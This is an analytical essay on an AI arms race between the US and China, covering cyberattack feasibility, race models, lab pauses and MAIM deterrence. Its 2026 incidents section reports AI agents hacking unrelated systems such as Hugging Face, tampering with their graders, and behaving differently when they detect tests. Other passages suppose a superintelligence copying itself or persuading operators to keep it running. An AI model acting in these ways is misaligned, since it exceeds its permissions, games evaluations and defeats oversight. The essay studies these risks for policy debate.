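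The attacker would then have to get into the enemy's networks without being noticed. As evidence that this is possible, Rendall and colleagues cite investigations, published in August 2026, into a hack of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Human spies have done harder things. In the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management revealed in 2015, Chinese intelligence spent months inside federal networks and took the security files of millions of people. Both cases are only partial evidence, because neither target was the kind of closed military network from which a major power would launch a cyberattack.

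Everything after that is conjecture. The attacker would have to find every means of cyber retaliation, including any access the enemy had planted years earlier in the attacker's own power grid or telephone system. Pruet and colleagues list as an open question whether AI can infer protected information from unprotected information.

It would also have to disable all of these at about the same time and know that it had succeeded. Past experience gives little reason to expect this to work. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that cyber operations have almost always been tactical, because attackers could not confidently predict their effects, struggled with complicated classification rules and had too few experts. He expects AI to help mainly with the shortage of experts. Effects may remain hard to predict, because an attacker cannot rehearse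 on the real target. Fearon makes a similar objection to a disarming nuclear strike, and adds that defenders can use decoys and cut systems off from outside networks.

Finally, the victim would have to stay disabled long enough for the attacker to gain something lasting. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* argues that automated attacks are faster but more likely to be caught or go wrong, and that AI will help defenders more than attackers in the long run. It concludes that AI probably does not make a "cyber Pearl Harbor" more likely. Sulmeyer thinks AI will significantly increase what cyber operations can achieve strategically. They disagree about whether AI will make attacks more effective as well as faster. The tests of hacking skill don't settle this, because they measure success at separate tasks rather than control over the outcome of a whole campaign.

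A government that did acquire such a weapon might feel pressure to use it soon. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) states that surprise matters more in cyber conflict than in other kinds of fighting, and that cyber weapons are likely to be used in a first strike.

### Why advocates do not rely on restraint

A country with a decisive advantage might never have to fight. It could demand territory or political obedience, and other countries would give way because they expected to lose. Aschenbrenner also fears what a dictator could do at home. With obedient robot soldiers and police, and AI able to check every citizen for disloyalty, a ruler would no longer have to fear a coup or an uprising, so the dictatorship, unlike all past ones, might never end.

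Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know what the Chinese leadership intends, and that it might behave responsibly even with superintelligence. He thinks other countries should not have to gamble on it. He does not claim to know that American values are right. He prefers democracies because they leave room for competition and correcting mistakes. But he writes that anyone who controlled superintelligence would find it terribly tempting to crush opposition. By his own reasoning, a lead over China would protect freedom only if courts, legislatures and voters could still restrain the American government that held it.

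He considers an early treaty on safety "fanciful" because he thinks it would resemble a ban on all nuclear weapons. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to large cuts but kept thousands of nuclear weapons each. A side that cheated by building more would have gained little, because the other could still destroy it. If both had agreed to have none, the first to build a few in secret could have dominated the other. He thinks a country that broke an agreement on AI could gain a similar advantage by reaching superintelligence within months.

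This objection depends on the claim that a few months' lead is decisive. If it is not, a state would gain less by cheating, and a treaty would be easier to keep. If it is, the leader also faces a greater risk of attack. Pruet and colleagues point out that a lagging state has little reason to attack if AI brings its benefits gradually, but much more reason if it brings a decisive advantage abruptly. Aschenbrenner agrees that the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous".

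### Chips, secrets and computing power

Advocates of winning the race want to deny China advanced chips, as does Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Aschenbrenner praised the American export controls but expected them only to slow China down. In 2024 he estimated that Huawei's AI chips gave between a third and a half of the performance of equivalent Nvidia chips for the same money. He thought electricity would limit the largest data centres more than chips would, and China had added roughly as much generating capacity over the previous decade as the United States has in total. Dubach points out in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Washington has since loosened the controls, contrary to what Aschenbrenner expected.

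Chip controls achieve little if a rival can steal the results. Aschenbrenner worried about the theft of both research secrets and model weights. A secret, such as a better way to train models, might be explained in an hour's phone call. The weights, the numbers that make up the finished system, would give a thief the automated researcher. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his warning that key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months unless security improved. That period ended in June 2026. Outsiders can't easily check whether he was right, because a successful spy would not reveal the theft.

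The leader also needs enormous computing power. Aschenbrenner wants it built in the United States and, according to Dubach, proposed that the government take over the leading AI laboratories. So far companies have paid for most of the computing. Private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $100 billion in 2024, comparable to the Pentagon's research and development budget that year. Pruet and colleagues say it is still uncertain whether a country with ten times its rival's computing power would make discoveries decisively faster. If the important capabilities need far more computing than anyone has yet used, perhaps only the United States and China can reach them. If they need little, small groups could too, and a national lead would offer less protection.

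The armed forces would have to use what the companies build. The Washington Times (2025) reported that after a closed briefing before Mitre's hearing, Senator Mike Rounds said the Pentagon must "rapidly harness" AI to outpace its adversaries in cyberspace. Mitre advised the government to look for possible routes to a wonder weapon and to plan in case China gets ahead.

### Spending a lead on safety

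Many people who fear loss of control want AI development to slow down. Aschenbrenner argues that only a country with a comfortable lead can do so without being overtaken. Suppose its researchers need six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure they can control their systems. If the country is two years ahead, it can stop for six months and keep a lead of a year and a half, but if it is only two months ahead, stopping would put it four months behind, so it probably won't. A comfortable lead would also let the country give a large share of its computing power to safety research.

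This is a good reason to prefer a large lead to a small one. It is a weaker reason to race, because the leader has to be willing to give up its lead. It must also know roughly how far ahead it is, which is hard to judge in AI. And a developer well ahead of China may have another American company close behind. Pruet and colleagues observe that few countries produce frontier models but that many groups are not far behind.

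Trying to widen the lead may also make the rival move faster. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that belief in an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage could itself drive an all-out race, which they consider a serious danger to the United States. In a talk summarised in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre made the related point that progress on one of his five problems can make another worse.

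Sarah Kreps defends speed for a different reason. She thinks the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI when governments can't tell what their rivals have, and that a faster and more open race might shorten it. Her argument holds even if the United States doesn't win, but it depends on openness, which is hard for a government guarding its laboratories against spies.

### "They are racing anyway" and "the leader sets the rules"

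Advocates have two main answers to critics who call this reckless. One is that China is racing anyway, so American restraint would only change who wins. The public evidence doesn't show that China is racing today, and suggests its government is more interested in using AI widely. Aschenbrenner himself wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Chinese leadership woke up to AGI. The answer is more convincing as a warning that China could change course quickly, especially if it had stolen a finished model. If the United States waited for proof that China was racing, it might lose its lead before the proof came.

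The other answer is that the leader sets the rules. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to offer China a deal once it is clear that America will win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems. As a precedent, he cites American help with civilian nuclear technology for countries that agreed not to build nuclear weapons.

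The nuclear precedent only partly supports Aschenbrenner. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 but did not secure an international system of control. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, and although American power helped uphold it, the United States had negotiated it with the Soviet Union, its main rival, which by then had a large arsenal of its own. Aschenbrenner's deal would also require China to believe that a country able to dominate it would keep a promise to leave it alone. If China did not believe this, it might try to sabotage the American projects before they succeeded, which is one of the dangers the deal is supposed to prevent.

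## The case for restraint: a race could end in loss of control

Critics of racing often agree with its advocates that superintelligence could give one country power over all the others, but they see this as a reason to slow down. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues described three dangers of a race to AGI or superintelligence. At most one country can win, and it may not be the United States. The race could also cause a war. Finally, the winner could lose control of the AI it built, in which case no country would win. The first two dangers are familiar from earlier arms races, but the third is new because nuclear weapons don't pursue goals of their own.

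The third danger also gives rivals a common interest. No government gains if another loses control of a superintelligent system, because the system could harm everyone. Rendall and colleagues therefore want countries to share what they learn about making AI safe. They note that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which prevent people from using nuclear weapons without authorization. Sharing safety knowledge helps only if AI developers take the time to apply it.

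### Why a race could weaken control

Rendall and colleagues argue that AGI is faster and easier to develop without regard for safety. A government determined to be first would give researchers less time to learn how to control the system, and would move money and staff away from that work. It might also accept risks that it would otherwise reject. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom they quote, fear that officials could tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative were falling behind.

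A single reckless developer could cause a loss of control. If ten laboratories think a system is too dangerous to run and an eleventh disagrees, the eleventh can run it and expose everyone to the risk. A 2020 survey found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, and the people behind several of them dismissed safety concerns.

People might not be able to correct the mistake afterwards. A superintelligent system could copy itself across the internet or persuade its operators to leave it running. In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Lukas Gloor suggests that the system could send its code to foreign governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world. Rivalry between states would make that offer harder to refuse.

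Rendall and colleagues do not claim that a superintelligent system would necessarily act against people. Some philosophers think a sufficiently intelligent AI would arrive at sound moral views. Others disagree, and even a system that knew what was right might not do it.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) examine what else follows from the assumptions of people who want to race. These people assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first.

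If both are true, a racing country has to get past three barriers. Its rivals may attack the project before it is finished. If they do not, the country must control a system that could defeat the world's strongest armed forces. If it succeeds, the few people in charge of the system could still overpower the rest of their country. Katzke and Futerman note that we want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. A superintelligent system would likewise have to refuse some orders from its operators, and a hurried, secret project would leave little time to decide which ones.

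They argue that a decisive advantage would make loss of control both worse and more likely. It would be worse because the system could, by assumption, defeat any army sent against it. It would be more likely because a decisive advantage requires very fast progress, since rivals would otherwise keep up, steal the results or intervene. At that speed, methods that control one generation of AI may fail on a far more capable one built soon afterwards.

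The point about likelihood is less certain. A more powerful system is not necessarily harder to control, and fast progress might also produce better tools for controlling it. The argument also applies only to people who expect a decisive advantage. As Katzke and Futerman accept, an official who wants better AI than China's for ordinary military or economic reasons can pursue it without contradiction. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) similarly asks those who do expect AI to decide everything why they assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

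A government might understand all this and still race. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they do not. They consider a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of their own, whether China uses it to dominate them or loses control of it. A government that cares only about its own survival will build the system, even though this puts all of humanity at risk.

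Katzke and Futerman think that a race is nevertheless avoidable, because it is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears that the other will. In their illustration, each side scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. (Their printed table has the 2 and the 0 the other way round, which contradicts their explanation.)

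Suppose a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. Holding back is then worth 10p, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, so the government should hold back if p is greater than 1/9. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 instead of 10, p would have to be greater than 1/2. If winning alone were worth more than mutual restraint, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and a leader who expects to win and keep control may see it that way.

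Whether restraint is rational depends largely on how likely each government thinks loss of control is. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence, which governments would need some way to verify.

### How much safety a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of competing teams that trade safety for speed. Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. It chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

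A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. The team does not mind who succeeds if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that enmity is complete. The leader has a capability of 0.8 and the laggard 0.2, so the lead is 0.6. The laggard gains nothing from the leader's success and therefore loses nothing by dropping all precautions, which gives it a score of 0.2. To stay ahead, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.6, because 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. It then wins, with a 40 per cent chance of disaster. If its lead were only 0.3, its safety level could be at most 0.3, and the chance of disaster would be 70 per cent.

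In this model, the same lead is safer when enmity (e) is lower. The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so halving enmity does as much for safety as doubling the lead. With a lead of 0.3 and an e of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.6. To overtake, the laggard would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, so winning would be worth less than 0.3 to it. If it lets the leader win, it has a 60 per cent chance of an outcome that it values at 0.5, which is also worth 0.3. The laggard therefore gains nothing by cutting precautions.

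Armstrong and colleagues also averaged over all possible capabilities and varied what the teams know. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas with μ set at 2. At that value, differences in skill can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams and enmity | Teams know no capabilities, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
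|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The risk rises with enmity and, in these cases, with the number of teams. Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised that it also rises when teams have more information. If teams know the race is close, the leader gives up safety to stay ahead, whereas teams that know nothing must weigh a certain increase in risk against an uncertain gain in speed. This finding counts against Sarah Kreps's hope that a more open race would be less dangerous. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy also makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

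They acknowledge that real teams, unlike those in the model, have only rough ideas of each other's abilities, dislike some rivals more than others, and adjust their behaviour over time. The model also leaves out theft, sabotage, regulation and the choice not to build. In the model, every precaution slows a team down, although a system that follows instructions reliably may also be more useful. Nobody can measure c, s or e for a real laboratory, so the 40 and 70 per cent figures are not forecasts. The model is more useful for showing which changes make a race safer.

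### What AI agents did in 2026

The summer of 2026 brought more evidence that developers can lose control of existing systems, at least briefly. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, without being asked to. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. The agents also tried to break into the software that graded their performance. Amodei wrote that similar but less serious incidents had happened across the industry, including at his own company, Anthropic.

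Rendall and colleagues treat the investigations of these events as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to get rewards. They add that advanced systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently as a result. A developer could therefore get good test results from a system that later behaves badly.

Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the hacks could be evidence of either an uncontrollable technology or ordinary negligence across the industry. Better security might fix the negligence without fixing AI systems that have the wrong goals. But if companies were careless because they were in a hurry, either explanation would support the argument against racing.

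### Slowing down while staying ahead

Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026). The number of signatories soon passed 1,200 and included Amodei and two other founders of Anthropic. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, stresses that they asked for preparations, not an immediate slowdown. OpenAI helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

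Amodei went further in September. He said he had changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack showed what badly aligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling advanced AI. Now, he argued, even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

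He proposed three steps:

1. AI companies give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

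Amodei does not want the United States to lose its lead through restraint. Anthropic argues that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment", and Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Amodei thinks the size of the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down. Like Aschenbrenner, he wants to use part of the lead for safety. In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues' model, he would reduce enmity between American companies while trying to preserve the lead over China. His support for tighter chip controls could increase enmity between the two countries, and the reaction in Beijing suggests that it has not helped.

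Some writers think America's lead over China leaves plenty of room for restraint. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slower American development would slow China too. If so, a pause would shorten the American lead by less than the length of the pause.

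### Can companies stop?

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its safety policy's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that it did so to avoid slowing down. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, by June it had made another pledge that applied only if every rival slowed down too. This is what the race model would predict of companies that fear losing.

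But companies have also stopped or delayed work. Amodei said that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei rejected a general stop or pause but announced further steps at Anthropic. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027, to improve alignment and protect the model's weights. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company will delay further if the improvements are not good enough by then, and it has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 to follow.

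Anthropic will also try out a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to make later ones more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and says the driver should stop rather than slow down a little. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Anthropic's models remain before AI reaches a critical level. A 14-day wait for each would add only 12 weeks. The legal minimum that Amodei proposes would add about 12 to 18 months, much closer to the year or two he asked for in September. Even that estimate assumes companies do not use the waiting time to prepare the next model in other ways.

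Outsiders also cannot check much of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date and that the company decides for itself when its safeguards are ready. The newsletter still accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because the company's October share prospectus had already mentioned the delay and a false statement there would carry legal risks. Meanwhile, Anthropic's commercial releases continued. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should regulate itself and notes that the company asking for a slower race is currently winning it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Anthropic, by trying to lead in both capability and safety, encourages rivals to race for both.

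These cases show that a company can stop for weeks or months, especially when it is ahead, but not that one would stop long enough to lose its place. OpenAI's pauses are somewhat better evidence of restraint under pressure, because Karpf thinks OpenAI is losing to Anthropic, but they followed embarrassing incidents. A regulator with the power to halt training, which Amodei now supports, would matter most when a company was close behind a rival and had the strongest reason to continue.

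### How likely is a catastrophe?

Estimates of the danger vary widely, partly because surveys ask different people different questions. The 2023 expert survey covered people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment at 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording. About 15 per cent of those invited took part, so people with strong views may be over-represented. Rendall and colleagues report that 40 per cent of the researchers in the same survey thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043, though such AI might not succeed in gaining power.

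Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, and 80 experts, and asked them to debate their estimates in teams. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, while the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. For a disaster caused by AI that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were about 2 and 12 per cent. Months of debate did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates.

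AI researchers know the technology but may have no special skill at forecasting social catastrophes. Superforecasters have proved themselves mainly on questions that resolve within a few years. Both surveys also predate the incidents of 2026, so neither shows how experts have reacted to them.

Sceptics reply that those incidents do not show a path to extinction. Amodei himself acknowledges that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. In 2025 a RAND team including Michael Vermeer looked for ways AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or changes to the climate. It concluded that an AI system would need to aim at extinction, gain control of key physical systems, deceive people long enough to avoid being stopped, and survive without human maintenance. The agents of 2026 showed some skill at hacking and evading rules, but they depended on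 data centres that people run and supply.

However, the RAND team could not rule out extinction, and systems that keep improving may meet more of these conditions later. James Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that people could not conceive of viruses before modern medicine, yet viruses were still dangerous. This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses the threat because it is hard to picture, but it does not show that the threat is probable. Rose Hadshar, whose 2023 review Rendall and colleagues also cite, found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none.

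Even a low estimate can justify some restraint. Applied to a population of about 8 billion, the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent implies an expected loss of some 30 million lives, without counting future generations. That would easily justify precautions that reduced the American advantage by 1 or 2 per cent. It would less clearly justify giving up the lead altogether, because that could also be dangerous.

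## The case for deterrence: sabotage, resilience and assurance

A government that wants a slower race could threaten to use force to stop a rival that refuses to slow down. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) argued that powerful states would do this. They called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each state holds back from a bid for AI dominance because it expects the others to sabotage the attempt. The name recalls the "mutual assured destruction" of the Cold War, when each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

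### How MAIM would work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a state should fear a rival's superintelligence whether or not the rival can control it. If the rival keeps control, it could overwhelm everyone else, as the conquistadors did the Aztecs (quoted in Mazarr, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*). If the rival loses control, the system could harm people in every country. Promises of peaceful use would not help much. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that American promises would not reassure Russia, for example.

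They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and could set off an intelligence explosion. People would have few chances to notice that something had gone wrong.

Hendrycks and Khoja believe that states can sabotage such projects because of how companies now build AI. A leading model needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. In 2025 they described security at most laboratories as "remarkably lax". A powerful state could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

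The attacks would form an escalation ladder, on which each step does more damage and is harder to hide:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building.
2. Agents covertly spoil training runs or damage equipment, for example by paying local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables.
3. Hackers openly attack the rival's data centres.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy data centres or their power supply.
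5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The lower steps give the rival a chance to back down before anyone fires a missile. To keep the ladder stable, Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss in advance which projects they would not tolerate, to link sabotage to specific security interests, and eventually to let each other verify what their data centres are doing. They also want governments to avoid hardening AI projects against sabotage in ways a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) adds that supporters of MAIM could build data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

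A government that left its most valuable computers open to attack would be doing something similar to what the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972, when they agreed to limit their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

### A forecast and a recommendation

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predicted that powerful states will sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence, or deter it by threatening to. They also recommended that governments preserve this mutual vulnerability and make it more orderly. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complained that the earlier paper blurred the prediction and the recommendation. Someone could expect governments to sabotage each other and still think it a terrible idea.

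Delaney later quantified the forecast, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. He gave a 60 per cent chance that China, expecting this, would attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 per cent. These estimates are one researcher's judgements, and a six-month delay is much less than the lasting balance that Hendrycks and his co-authors want.

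Whether MAIM would be a good policy depends partly on values. Delaney compares three outcomes: a war that goes nuclear, a negotiated slowdown, and an American race to superintelligence without interference. People who think researchers cannot make AI safe without a long pause may accept some risk of war to get one, while those who expect a nuclear winter to be catastrophic may not. Wildeford and Delaney also mention a drawback that matters to Americans, which is that MAIM would lock in the present balance of power and give up the chance to use AI to make the world more democratic.

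Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics often blame MAIM for dangers that come with any race to superintelligence. They argue that governments will be tempted to sabotage each other with or without a doctrine, so agreeing on some rules is better. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks rejecting MAIM would remove the temptation. But a public threat adds its own danger, because a leader who has promised to stop a rival may feel obliged to attack on weak evidence.

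### When does racing pay?

A simple calculation shows what the threat of sabotage has to achieve. Suppose a government values success in the race at 100 and restraint at 30. Sabotage would cost it 20, so a failed project is worth −20. Let q be the probability that the rival detects the project, attacks it as a result and stops it. Racing is then worth:

100(1 − q) − 20q = 100 − 120q

This is more than 30 as long as q is below 70/120, or about 58 per cent. The threat therefore deters only a government that believes q is higher than that. Saboteurs who rely on secret access to a rival's computers have difficulty creating that belief, because if they reveal the access to make the threat convincing, the rival can close it.

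Sabotage works only if the rival notices in time, decides to act, and succeeds. If each step has an 80 per cent chance given the one before, q is only 51 per cent and racing is still the better choice. Each step would need a chance of about 84 per cent for q to reach the threshold.

The values are invented, and other values give very different thresholds. If the rival would carry on racing anyway, restraint might be worth 0 instead of 30, and q would have to exceed 83 per cent. If the government feared losing control of its own system, it might value success at only 60, and the threshold would fall to about 38 per cent. Root (2026) finds something similar in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, which presents a series of game-theory models for RAND. In these models, growing risks from misuse, badly aligned AI and the spread of dangerous systems could create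 conditions for cooperation.

### Would a rival notice in time?

Wildeford and Delaney point out that AI development has no event as clearly distinct from routine research as a nuclear attack is. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge both what a laboratory had built and what the system could do.

Even the developers find this difficult, according to *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligence. MIRI published the essay, but the views are his own. Developers have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and they can make a model considerably more capable after training it. A model that programs better is probably also better at AI research, so spies cannot simply look for a project dedicated to building a dangerous model.

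Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at the point where a huge fleet of AI systems engineers the next generation with full autonomy. A government could approach that line in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as "salami slicing". For example, a company that already relies on AI agents for engineering could hand over the remaining work one task at a time, and rival governments might never see a clear moment to act.

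The line may also come too late. In his MIRI essay, Abecassis warns that a recursion could go too fast for a rival to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja take this to mean days or weeks, and answer that most projections give months to years, which would leave time to disrupt it. Delaney sees a difficulty at both extremes, because China may miss progress that is too fast, and the United States may never gain a lead worth attacking if progress is too slow.

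Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs exact red lines. American generals have suggested that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have not said how destructive an attack would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid, so a vague threat can work. But everyone would recognise a national blackout, whereas two governments could disagree about whether anything dangerous was happening at an AI laboratory.

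Inspections would reduce the uncertainty. MIRI's author objects that this reasoning is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to attack but is supposed to obtain them by threatening to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to start with espionage and move towards verification because they would prefer verification to an all-out race. That requires spies to learn enough at the start, but developers have good reasons to keep them out. Anthropic, for example, postponed training its next model partly to protect its weights. Delaney suggests that a government in favour of MAIM should not aim for the highest level of cybersecurity, but weaker security would also make it easier for thieves to take a model.

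Poor information could lead to attacks on harmless projects. In a joint critique, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND warned that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". They feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a government has less reason to hold back if it may be sabotaged anyway. Suppose, in the calculation above, that a government which holds back still has a 20 per cent chance of losing its ordinary AI projects to mistaken sabotage. Restraint is then worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 20 = 20, and the threshold rises from 58 to 67 per cent.

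### Would sabotage stop the project?

A state can deter an action by making it likely to fail, which strategists call deterrence by denial, or by threatening to retaliate even if the action succeeds, which they call deterrence by punishment. Sabotaging an AI project is mainly denial, so it has to stop the project or at least delay it long enough to matter.

MIRI's author doubts that sabotage would work. Engineers watch a model closely during training and can go back to a copy saved before the damage. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have hit. AI chips are spread across many places and run by different companies, some of which could switch off the power once they noticed an attack. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers could rebuild data centres, spread training across many sites, or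 move it into protected ones. A finished model is a set of files, so copies stored elsewhere would survive if the building where it was trained were destroyed.

According to Mazarr, the RAND critics argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja have fewer targets in mind, because companies concentrate frontier training in very large data centres. An attack on a few sites might well stop a training run, but stopping a country's entire AI effort would be much harder.

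Tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments, provide a little evidence. A MIRI author reports that American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly, and that both then developed AI more slowly. He had not seen cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt development, though he admits that the sample is small.

Sabotage that only delays a project may not deter much. If a sabotaged project still had an even chance of winning later, it would be worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30, the same as restraint. Racing would then be worth more than restraint at any q below 100 per cent. Sabotage might still help the attacker, because a state six months behind could use a six-month delay to catch up.

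The RAND critics also argue, in a passage Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a government that stops its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well race and hope to escape attack. Restraint would then be worth −20 in the calculation, and sabotage would again deter only if it were certain.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if a government races anyway. Early attacks would show the government that its rivals were serious and push it towards less dangerous methods. It would also have to spend money on protection instead of research. If it still refused to negotiate, its rivals would know it was hostile and could consider "sober next steps".

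These benefits are real, but the last step takes the threat beyond sabotage. If it raised the racer's loss from 20 to 200, the threshold would fall to about 23 per cent. Punishment can therefore deter even when the attacker is unlikely to carry it out. MIRI's author warns that punishment is also more likely than denial to cause escalation, especially if it involves attacking targets unrelated to AI. He would prefer to draw red lines much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power. These activities are easier to monitor and stop, but limiting them would delay some of AI's benefits.

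### Would the victim retaliate?

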